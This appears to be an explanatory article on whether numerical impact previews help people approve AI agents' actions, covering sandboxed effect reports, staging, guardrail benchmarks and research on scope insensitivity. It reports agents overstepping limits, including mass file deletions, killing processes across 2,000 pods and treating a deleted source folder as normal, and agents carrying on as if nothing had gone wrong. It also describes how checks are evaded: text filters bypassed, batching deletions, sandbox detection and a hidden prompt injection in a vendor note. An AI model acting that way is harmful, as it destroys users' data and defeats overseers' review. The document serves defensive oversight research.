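# Do numerical impact previews help people judge what an AI agent is about to do?

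## What an impact preview is and how to tell whether it helps

An impact preview is a short statement of what an AI agent's next action will do, shown to the person who decides whether to allow it. It may include how many records the action will change, what it will cost, or whether it can be undone. Engineers who manage servers have used such previews for years. The newer question is whether previews, and particularly the numbers in them, help people who supervise AI agents.

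An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It is built on a language model, which can only produce text on its own. A developer connects the model to tools, such as one that deletes files or one that sends email. When the model writes a request in the right format, known as a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. One task can take dozens of tool calls. Programmers have adopted agents quickly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. They also explain that checking an agent's finished work is not enough, because a command can delete data or a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the agent hands over.

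Agents make many tool calls without asking anyone. For others, the software shows an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the action before the agent carries it out. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system whose agents browse the web and handle files, requires approval for actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or buying something, but not for typing a harmless search query. A language model decides which actions need approval and is instructed to ask when in doubt.

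An ordinary prompt mostly describes the action. An example in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a label ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The four options are yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to automated checking, and no. The prompt doesn't describe the command's consequences. That is probably fine for a routine test run, but if a command deletes things, the person has to work out the effect from its text.

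The standard model for a better preview is Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and other infrastructure to match a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the program compares the configuration with what already exists, prints each difference, and ends with a count such as "Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 4 to destroy." If told to destroy everything it manages, it first prints "There is no undo" and proceeds only if the user types "yes". The count can surprise even the engineer who wrote the configuration. In one of HashiCorp's examples, changing a single setting produces a plan to add one resource and destroy one, because Terraform can't edit that resource in place and has to delete and recreate it.

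Agent Polis' *Impact Preview for AI Agents*, an open-source package, aims to be a "Terraform plan" for agents. It intercepts a proposed action, analyses it, shows the reviewer the old and new versions of whatever would change, and runs the action only after approval. In the developers' example, an agent wants to edit a configuration file so that a program connects to the live production database instead of a test copy. The preview shows both lines and a warning at "critical", the highest of four risk levels, but no number. The current version previews changes to files. Previews of database operations, which would naturally include a count of affected records, are still planned.

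Design advice on previews is ahead of current products. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that nearly all participants were dissatisfied with one task and attributed this to the agent sending an email without showing it first. It recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders, but notes that previews take time to generate and may be impractical when each step depends on the result of the last. Microsoft's *Pattern 16A* advises designers to convey consequences before the user acts when stakes are high or undoing is hard, to be as specific as possible, and to halt everything only for severe consequences. The pattern belongs to a guideline, *Convey the consequences of user actions*, about how a user's behaviour will change the AI system later, as when tagging one person in a photo app affects other photos.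 Applying the pattern to the approval of an agent's action is natural but goes beyond that purpose, and the pattern is advice rather than an experimental result.

### The duplicate contacts

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to remove duplicate contacts from an address book. The agent looks for matches and then proposes to delete 4,120 of the 4,300 entries. The software will keep a backup for 30 days.

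An ordinary prompt would show the user a label like "Remove duplicate contacts" and a command. The label matches what the user asked for, so there is little reason to refuse. A preview adds the scale of the action, here 4,120, which is how much the action affects, counted in records, people, money or some other unit. It also adds a comparison figure, here 4,300, which shows whether the first number is large. The usual value or the amount the user requested could also serve as the comparison. The backup bears on reversibility, which is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can do it, and what it would take.

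The deletion would remove about 96% of the address book and leave 180 entries. If the agent is right that the removed entries are duplicates, the average person had roughly 24 entries. That can happen, for example when a faulty connection between a phone and an email account copies the same list repeatedly. It seems more likely that the agent treated a shared detail, such as a company's switchboard number, as proof that two entries were the same person. The figures give the user an excellent reason to check a few of the matches first, though they don't show that the deletion is wrong. The backup makes a mistake less serious if the user notices the missing contacts within 30 days and knows how to restore them.

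Real agents propose actions on this scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units a computing cluster uses to run software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

### What has to go right

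The preview can save the contacts from deletion only if its figure is correct. The software has to count what the delete call will actually remove, which may differ from what the agent predicts.

The user then has to notice the figure and understand it. Understanding depends partly on the user's numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities) and partly on the figure itself. Psychologists use "evaluability" to mean how easily a person can tell whether a figure is large or small, good or bad. The figure 4,120 has low evaluability for someone who has no idea how long the address book is, and the comparison figure raises it. Chances are harder to convey than counts, and designers have developed formats for them. A natural frequency states a chance as counts from one group of cases ("3 of 100 clean-ups like this one deleted a contact that the user wanted"). An icon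 array shows the same chance as a grid of 100 symbols with three marked.

A user can understand a figure and still give it too little weight. Scope insensitivity means that a judgement changes little or not at all when the quantity at stake changes a great deal. For example, someone who would feel about equally uneasy at 41 deletions and at 4,120 has read the number but isn't using it to decide.

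The user also has to act on the unease, which depends partly on the options offered. A sensible user at this point wants to look at the list before answering. Agent Polis lets a reviewer modify a proposed action as well as approve or reject it, and Claude Code has a field for attaching a reason to a refusal. If the only options are yes and no, a worried user in a hurry may well press yes.

Finally, all of this has to remain true after a person has seen many prompts. Habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, is a serious problem for approval prompts. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, people caught far fewer planted dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most prompts by default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic still advises them to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and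 a preview could help most with those decisions.

A preview works only if all of these conditions hold. If they were independent, and the figure were correct 90% of the time, and likewise noticed, understood, properly weighed and acted on, the preview would work only about 59% of the time, before any habituation. Evidence about one condition doesn't show that the others hold, so a format that people understand better may or may not lead them to refuse more bad actions. This matters because no published experiment seems to have varied only the number in an agent's approval prompt. Anyone judging numerical previews has to infer a good deal from research on risk communication, security warnings and how people respond to quantities in general.

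### Two approval rates

An experiment on impact previews would most obviously measure how often people approve actions they should have refused. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this the unsafe approval rate, the share of unsafe actions that a reviewer approves. In their study, 80 volunteers judged proposed actions through four interfaces, and even with the best one they approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

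The unsafe approval rate is easy to game on its own, because a reviewer who refuses every action scores zero even though the agent can then do nothing. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer approves. If the contacts preview came with a red banner warning that records would be permanently destroyed, it would probably stop the mistaken clean-up. But it would also stop the user whose address book did contain 24 copies of everyone. If the banner appeared for every deletion, it would stop some users with a dozen ordinary duplicates too.

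Measuring either rate requires deciding which actions are unsafe, and that depends on what the user wanted. Deleting the 4,120 entries is unsafe if they belong to different people but fine otherwise. Larger counts also don't always mean more harm. In Hossain and colleagues' introductory example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into attaching a file of raw invoice rows. A numerical preview of that email would show one file and one recipient.

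### Telling better judgement from more caution

Signal detection theory provides a way to interpret the two rates together. The version here follows Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). In this model, each request gives the reviewer some sense of danger, and the reviewer refuses when that feeling passes a threshold. Unsafe requests feel more dangerous on average, but not every time, so the ranges for safe and unsafe requests overlap. A preview could separate the ranges, so that the reviewer tells safe requests from unsafe ones more reliably, or it could just lower the threshold, so that the reviewer refuses more of both.

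Let H be the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer refuses, and F the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. H is one minus the unsafe approval rate, and F is one minus the legitimate approval rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell unsafe actions from acceptable ones, and it grows as the ranges separate. The second, c, measures where the threshold sits. It is 0 when the reviewer leans neither way, and negative when the reviewer leans towards refusing. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses that reading.)

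In the invented results below, one preview raises only caution and the other raises discrimination.

| | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 31% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Alarming preview | 16% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Informative preview | 16% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

For the alarming preview, z(H) is 1.0 and z(F) is 0, so d′ is 1.0. This is the same d′ as with no preview, but c falls to −0.5. For the informative preview, z(H) is also 1.0 but z(F) is −1.0, so d′ doubles to 2.0. Reporting only unsafe approvals would make the two previews look equally good.

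The difference looks starker when unsafe actions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, either preview cuts the number of unsafe approvals from about six to about three. But the alarming preview adds 186 refusals of safe actions, while the informative one reduces such refusals by 147.

More caution may still be worth 186 needless refusals if each of those 20 actions would wipe out a company's records. But making people more cautious doesn't require a number. Stanislaw and Todorov mention research on juries in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. A stern sentence in a prompt could plausibly have the same effect. Unlike such a sentence, an accurate figure is supposed to look different for a good clean-up and a bad one. If it does, d′ should rise.

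Overall accuracy can't replace this analysis because it also depends on how readily a person says yes. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d′ of about 2, because one of them says yes more often. In the table, the alarming preview lowers accuracy from 69% to 67% on an even mix of requests, though the reviewer is no worse at telling the requests apart.

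The measure separates discrimination from caution only if both ranges follow normal curves with the same spread. The experimenter can't check this from approve-or-refuse decisions alone and would also need graded ratings, such as how sure each person was. The measure also gives no usable score when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This will often happen in approval studies. Each volunteer in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, for example, saw only six unsafe actions, and a careful person can refuse all six. One common correction adds half a refusal to each count and one to each number of trials, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93. With so few trials, the correction has a large effect on an individual's score, so it is safer to compare the two raw rates first.

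## How the figures in a preview are produced and where they go wrong

Correct figures are harder to produce for an agent's commands than for a Terraform plan. Terraform makes every change itself, so it can list them all in advance. An agent usually works through a shell, a text interface for running commands, where it can start any program on the machine. The command often reveals little about what that program will do.

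*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove build artifacts (files that the computer generates from source code and can regenerate) and then recompile the project. The agent proposes "make clean && make". The program make runs whatever commands the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one workspace, those commands delete the folder build/, as the user wanted. In another, the same proposed command deletes src/ and .git/, which hold the source code and its version history.

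Software can try to tell these cases apart by reading the command, asking a model to predict its effect, doing a dry run, running it in a sandbox, or letting the command change staged files that the user reviews later.

### Reading the command

The simplest method compares the command's text with a list of patterns. It usually produces a warning or a refusal, not a figure. *Agent Polis*, for instance, only flags shell commands that look dangerous. A pattern matcher finds an ordinary build command in both workspaces. It could refuse every "make clean", but that would block a command programmers use routinely.

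Some tools also look up information beyond the command's text. *Termaxa*, a program that checks coding agents' shell commands, can query a database. For a command that would delete a table of users, the preview in its documentation shows "rows (estimate) : 50,000" and names three other tables that refer to that one. Termaxa takes the estimate from statistics that the database keeps for planning queries, which may be out of date, instead of counting the rows. Without a database connection, it can only analyse the command's text.

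Filters that judge commands by their text have contributed to problems in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, most of them from GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Such filters contributed to 52 of the 290. Someone who blocks `rm`, the usual deletion command, still has to block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others.

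In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effects. Some of these commands were long one-liners that few people could follow. Others were short, such as "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help. The agent's own account isn't a good substitute. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

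People rarely post about approvals that went fine, so 31 in 290 isn't the rate at which such prompts cause harm. Better previews wouldn't have helped in 80 of the other reports, where actions went through on automatic approval without a prompt.

### Asking a model to predict the effect

A language model can read the command and the Makefile to predict what "clean" will delete. This works when the model can find and read the relevant files. It works less well when the Makefile runs a compiled program, because the source code may not be available.

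*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured how well models predict what a tool will return. Another model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it out of 100. The best score for terminal commands was about 59, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored. Newer models would probably do better. But the scoring was lenient when the output depended on existing files. The prediction then only had to be plausible, because a simulator without access to the files can't determine their contents. This matters for previews because the number of records a deletion will match also depends on existing data.

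Simulated tool results look much more realistic when the simulator has access to the real environment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that giving a simulator the original conversation, the codebase, past tool calls and read-only network services raised its win rate against real tool results from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean parity. But a realistic result can still be wrong, since "412 rows deleted" looks just as real as "4,120 rows deleted".

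Predictions can also miss the rare risky actions that a preview is meant to catch. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models on recorded agent tasks. A model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, because most actions were harmless. The models were also worse at predicting later steps than the next one.

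The same study gave predictions to agents as advice. On office-style digital tasks, a safety score fell by 3.4 points for one model and rose by 2.6 for another. Some safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so the agents may have been reacting partly to the presence of a warning rather than its content. In signal detection terms, this looks more like general caution than discrimination, the ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

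*SafePred* (2026) reports more favourable results for a guardrail that uses predicted consequences. On one benchmark, the guardrail raised compliance with safety policies from 54.8% to 97.6%. However, an existing guardrail, HarmonyGuard, reached 92.9% on the same benchmark, so prediction probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

### Dry runs

A dry run executes the program but stops its changes from taking effect. Make's built-in dry run, "make -n clean", prints the commands in the recipe without running them. In the dangerous workspace, this would show the deletion of src/ if the Makefile itself names the folder. If the recipe calls a script, the dry run may print only the script's name.

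The Python package *consequence* replaces the functions through which a Python program deletes files, starts other programs or changes a database, then runs the program and lists what it tried to do. It keeps writes in a temporary layer, where the program can read them back. If it discarded them instead, a program that writes a configuration file and then reads it wouldn't find the file. The program might then take a branch that it would never take in a real run, and the preview would describe that branch.

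In one documented test, the package previewed a tool that updates databases. The plan ended with "11 to create, 1 to destroy", and the item to destroy was an old table that a single line in the update files would have dropped. The package also includes a script that runs a program twice on identical copies, once as a plan and once for real, and compares the effects, which is a sensible test for any preview software.

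The method misses whatever bypasses the replaced functions, such as compiled code that calls the operating system directly. An early version of *consequence* had a worse fault. It continued even when it failed to replace a function, and it once produced a clean plan for a program that dropped a table. The current version stops with an error.

### Running the command in a sandbox

CAPER, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, runs an agent's command before asking for approval. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command, and records every request it makes to the operating system. If an approver then allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

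The raw record, or trace, is far too long to read. Its median size was 62.5 KB in one set of tests, mostly routine activity such as loading libraries. CAPER turns it into an effects report in several steps:

- It subtracts the activity that the shell and the recording tool produce by themselves.
- It keeps lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, and output that the user would see. It also keeps reads of passwords and other secrets.
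- For each output or connection attempt, it lists the files that the same process had read beforehand, since their contents might be leaking.
- For small text files, it shows the lines that changed.
- If the report is still longer than about 4 KB, it groups entries by folder and then replaces them with counts.

The median report was 0.9 KB. Counts appear only when there is no room to list the items themselves, which seems like the right priority.

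One of the paper's examples shows why a count alone would be risky. An agent runs a script that is supposed to check a project's dependencies, but the script reads a file of credentials and tries to contact three outside addresses. A preview that counted changed files would show zero, because the script changes none.

The approver in CAPER is a language model, so the results show how useful the information is to a fairly capable reader. They don't show that people would read the reports, understand them or make better decisions.

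Wu, Chen and colleagues used two sets of tasks to compare CAPER with a rule checker (CARE), three models that classify text as safe or unsafe (TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard), Claude Code's auto mode, and YoloFS, a staging system. The first set, SABER, has 682 tasks, each with a legitimate request that can go wrong, for example by leaking a credential. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

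| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

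The gap on YoloFS-Ext is very large, but the researchers designed those tasks so that the command text would reveal nothing. SABER is a fairer test of everyday value, though some of CAPER's advantage over auto mode there comes from running the agent in a different program. When the researchers put CAPER inside Claude Code and kept everything else the same, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. CAPER's agent also safely completed fewer SABER tasks, 48.6% against 57.4% with no approval step.

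Comparing block rates on the dangerous tasks and their twins separates the ability to detect harmful commands from a general tendency to block. The classifier gpt-oss-safeguard blocked the harmful command in 14.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 15.7% of the twins, for a discrimination score (d′) of about zero. CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins, for a d′ of about 3.3.

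The most informative experiment changed only the evidence the approver received. In every version in the next table, the approver could read the full conversation and the command.

| Additional evidence | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

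Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations did (3.9% versus 7.8%, a difference of four tasks), but they did not reduce needless refusals. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that contained one. Predicted effects might therefore be adequate for warning of harm, but an approver who has to let ordinary work through needs observed effects.

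Removing the changed lines from the preview increased harm only in tasks where a tool overwrote a file. Harmful outcomes in those tasks rose from 3 to 10, while deletions were just as easy to catch without the changed lines. "One file modified" doesn't distinguish a harmless edit from replacing the whole program with a comment. But in another case, the approver blocked a database update based only on the database's size before and after. It shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB because the update also dropped three tables.

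With a weaker model as approver, showing observed effects cut the blocking of safe twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The increase is only eight tasks and may be chance, but it is also consistent with accurate evidence mainly making a mediocre reviewer more willing to approve actions. Nobody has tested whether human reviewers resemble the stronger model or the weaker one, so these findings may not carry over to people.

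Databases allow a similar rehearsal. In PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), one AI tries a proposed change on a copy of the database, and another reviews the request together with measurements from the copy. The company, which was testing its own product, reports that this setup blocked 12 of 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of safe ones. Again, no person did the reviewing. Still, a copy is probably the best source for a record count, because the software can run the deletion there and count the rows removed.

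### Staging changes for later review

Staging lets the agent work without prompting the user before every command, but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to do this. At the end of a session, it shows the user which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and the user can commit or discard the changes. The agent also gets a summary after each command and can return to an earlier state.

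Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted it as part of the job in the other three. For example, after one deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent remarked on the deletion but considered it normal. The changes remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment had no human reviewers and did not test whether users would.

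In the comparison with CAPER, YoloFS's 35.3% on the twin tasks counts harm still present in the files when the agent finished, before any user reviewed them. Its poor result on SABER is a more serious problem, because some of that harm came from sending credentials to outsiders, which discarding staged files can't undo. For this reason, YoloFS normally asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. According to *Cordon* (2026), an early check can block an action before it does damage, while a later check has more behaviour to examine but may come too late.

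### What a correct count leaves out

A sandbox can capture only what happens inside it. CAPER can detect that a program tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. The missing reply may also change what the program does next. A program can behave differently on another day, and a malicious one could detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions.

A tool can also misidentify what an action will affect. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the user had told the agent to modify only a test copy, but a Windows directory junction (a link that makes one folder appear inside another) led to the real files. If preview software had counted the files in the test copy without following the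 link, its figure would have been accurate for the copy but would have omitted the real files.

Other effects happen after the change itself. A Terraform plan may list only one altered resource even though dozens of services depend on it. Harness's *IaCM Blast Radius Agent* is meant to fill this gap with a map of dependencies and a risk score from 1 to 10. The map is useful, but the score comes partly from a language model's reasoning, so it is a judgement and shouldn't be given the same weight as a count.

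Harm can also build up over several actions. An agent that deletes 4,120 contacts in batches of 40 would produce 103 unremarkable previews. A running total would solve that problem, and a staged session provides one for files. A total wouldn't help when the steps differ in kind, as in Hossain and colleagues' study of permitted actions that together complete a forbidden workflow.

Finally, a count treats every item as equally valuable. Cross also reports that Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a page-renumbering task, though Dropbox's version history saved them. That was probably a small number of files, while a routine clean-up can delete thousands of build artifacts that nobody will miss. The unit matters too, because "1 to destroy" can refer to an empty table or to one with a million customers. This is a good reason to show the largest or least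 replaceable items as well as the count.

### Ranges, unknowns and wrong numbers

Sometimes the software can't determine a figure in advance. Terraform handles this well by using a placeholder. The sample output in Grafana's *Run terraform plan* shows a new folder's identifier as "(known after apply)" because the identifier doesn't exist yet. An agent's preview could similarly show "number of recipients unknown", or "at least 4,120" if a search stopped early. If the estimate comes from old statistics, a range or the date of the statistics would be less misleading than a round 50,000.

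A zero needs particular care because it can mean either that the software found no effects or that it failed to check for them. *consequence* prints an empty plan if the program crashes before doing anything, and its documentation tells users to check for an error message below it. CAPER's reports keep the counts of observed and omitted events even when the software has to cut nearly everything else. CAPER also instructs its approver not to treat the absence of a network connection as proof of safety.

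An exact but wrong figure could be worse than no figure. Suppose the address book returns its matches in pages of 100, and the preview software counts only the first page. The prompt shows "100 of 4,300 contacts", which looks like a reasonable clean-up, with no sign that the count is incomplete, and the user approves the deletion of 4,120. Without a figure, the user might have opened the list.

Even a correct figure can go out of date between the preview and the action, for instance if someone adds records. A database can guard against this by deleting the rows provisionally, comparing the total with the one the user approved, and cancelling the deletion if the two differ. CAPER avoids the problem for local files because the action has already run, and the user is approving whether to keep its result.

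## How people respond to large and small numbers, and what a comparison figure adds

A correct count of 4,120 deletions protects the address book only if the user would react differently to a count of 41. In some well-known experiments, people reacted almost identically to quantities that differed by a factor of four, ten or a hundred. In others, people were much more sensitive to size, and the results seem to depend partly on what people could compare the number with. This is the main argument for including a comparison figure in a preview.

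### Birds and pandas

In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the government to claim damages for the harm to nature, including the loss to people who would never visit the area. Economists estimate such losses with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay to prevent a given harm. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit, to test whether the method works.

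Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked three samples of people what they would pay to protect 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 migratory waterfowl respectively. All three samples gave essentially the same answer. If people cared about the birds themselves, their offers should have risen with the number, though not necessarily a hundredfold. A companion survey compared a programme against small oil spills with a programme against spills of every size, and the results were similar.

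Exxon had an interest in discrediting the method, and economists have since argued about the result's accuracy. The team says that Exxon had no influence on the design, and Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass the test. The result impressed a panel of experts that the US ocean agency had set up to assess such surveys. The panel decided that researchers who run them should have to show, using separate samples, that people's answers change with the size of the harm.

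Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, offered the explanation that people can value something by feeling or by calculation, and that feeling responds mostly to whether anything is at stake. According to the summary in Tan, Anderson and Basu's *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (2025), people who saw cute photographs of pandas offered about as much to save one panda as to save four, while people who saw dots instead offered much more for four. Feldman and Tam (2021) registered an attempt to repeat the work, in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, but its public record lists no outcome, so the panda result is less secure than its fame suggests.

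If the explanation is right, a user who goes by feeling will notice the difference between a clean-up that deletes no contacts and one that deletes some, but will be much less sensitive to the difference between deleting 41 and deleting 4,120. The explanation also implies that a more vivid preview, such as one with photographs of the people whose entries will be deleted, could make the user care more but pay less attention to the number of contacts.

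### A curve that flattens

Insensitivity is rarely total. Psychologists often describe the response to a quantity with a power function, in which the response grows with the quantity but more and more slowly. An example is

v(n) = n^0.3

where n is the number of items affected and v is the strength of the reaction. A hundredfold rise in n multiplies v by 100^0.3, which is about 4. Deleting 41 contacts scores about 3.0 on this scale and deleting 4,120 scores about 12.1. The exponent 0.3 is only an illustration. An exponent of 1 would make the reaction proportional to the number, and an exponent of 0 would make it the same for any number above zero, roughly as in the birds survey.

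*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment on how large people perceive the death tolls of wars to be. The estimated exponent was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. (The paper gives this as "three times", but that would need an exponent of 0.5.) When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost proportional. So changing the unit can sometimes remove most of people's insensitivity to the size of a number.

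Whether it is a mistake to react less to each additional unit depends on what is being counted. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, point out that this can be reasonable for ordinary goods, since a tenth loaf of bread is worth less to a household than the first. For lives at risk, they argue that concern should grow at least in proportion to the number, and faster once the losses threaten the survival of a whole group. Losing contacts is less serious, but the harm may grow in a similar way. Losing 82 is roughly twice as annoying as losing 41. Losing nearly all of them is disproportionately worse, because the user may have nobody left to ask for the missing phone numbers, yet people's reactions flatten most at these large losses.

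People can still make good decisions when the curve is flat, since 4,120 scores higher than 41. A user who refused everything that scored above 8, which corresponds to 1,024 deletions, would refuse the large clean-up and allow the small one every time. But reactions also vary with mood, hurry and whatever else is on the screen. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 9 points on this scale. Then d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, is (12.1 − 3.0) / 9, or about 1. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, the user would approve about 31% of the large deletions. A comparison figure could help by pushing the two scores further apart, or by giving the user a steadier idea of where the threshold should be.

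### How well the findings hold up

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues held the number of lives saved constant and varied the size of the group those lives came from. In one experiment, 54 students judged aid programmes, two of which would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each of these against programmes for jobs or roads, never against the other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly, about 44% of the students said that saving lives in the smaller camp was better, although nearly all of them had just agreed that the number saved was the same.

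In another experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. For a small camp, they rated the benefit at 6.46 on a scale from 0 to 8 and chose to send the plane 93% of the time. For a large camp, they rated the benefit at 4.54 and chose to send it 59% of the time. This experiment is more like an approval prompt, because the students considered one proposal at a time and had to say yes or no.

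Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated twice, once with an effect as large as the original and once with a considerably smaller one. The comparison of aid programmes failed to replicate. In all three attempts the effect was reversed, with people preferring to save the 4,500 lives in the larger camp.

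Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including how people compared the programmes, what they knew, and how strongly they put their own country first. The wording may also have contributed. In the plane experiment, the original students read that the plane would raise the share of need met from 5% to 50% in a small camp, but only from 5% to 7% in a large one. In the comparison of aid programmes, they had to work out the percentage themselves from the size of the camp. People may respond strongly to a printed percentage and much less to one they would have to calculate. This is speculative, but it would matter a lot for previews, where the designer decides what to print.

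The evidence from surveys of environmental values is also less discouraging than the birds study alone suggests. In a foreword to the second edition of Desvousges and colleagues' book, Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, describes a move towards choice experiments, in which respondents see several levels of harm and choose between them. When two researchers ran a choice experiment alongside a conventional survey, responses to the choice experiment were more sensitive to scope. Boyle thinks separate-sample tests are unusually demanding because respondents see only one level of injury but must give answers consistent with levels they never saw, whereas shoppers can compare alternatives. He also notes that choice experiments may exaggerate how much people would really pay, so more sensitivity doesn't guarantee more accurate answers overall.

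This is encouraging about people in general but not about approval prompts. Like someone in the birds survey, the user with the duplicate contacts has one number and nothing to compare it with.

People may also respond less to quantity when they judge harm than when they judge good. Across four experiments with 1,617 participants, Tan and colleagues described two people or companies that had done the same kind of thing in different amounts, and asked how much more praise or blame the one who had done more deserved. The scale ran from 1 ("equally") to 7 ("much more"). When one person had donated $350 and another $250, the average answer was 2.94. When they had stolen those amounts from their employers, it was 1.88. When one had spent 200 hours cleaning graffiti off walls and the other 100, the average was 3.71. When they had spent those hours vandalising walls, it was 2.77.

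Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to emotion. People judging the vandals did report a slightly more emotional approach than people judging the cleaners, but both groups placed themselves near the rational end of the scale, and the evidence for the link is correlational. A simpler explanation is that many people think stealing is wrong at any amount, so the extra $100 changes little. The participants could see both amounts, and the larger one still changed their blame only a little. This is mildly discouraging for impact previews, since most of them describe possible harm. But the experiments concerned deliberate wrongdoers, and a user who sees that an agent has misread a request isn't deciding how much to blame it.

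### Why a lone count is hard to judge

A 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee explains much of this. People imagined shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was in "like new" condition, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but when separate groups each saw only one, the group that saw the 10,000-entry dictionary offered more.

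This is probably because few people know how many entries a music dictionary ought to have. Someone who sees only one dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot but can see that a torn cover is a defect, so they base their price on the cover. The number of entries has low evaluability. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can easily judge the number, and they treat it as more important than the cover. Psychologists call seeing one option alone separate evaluation and seeing the options together joint evaluation.

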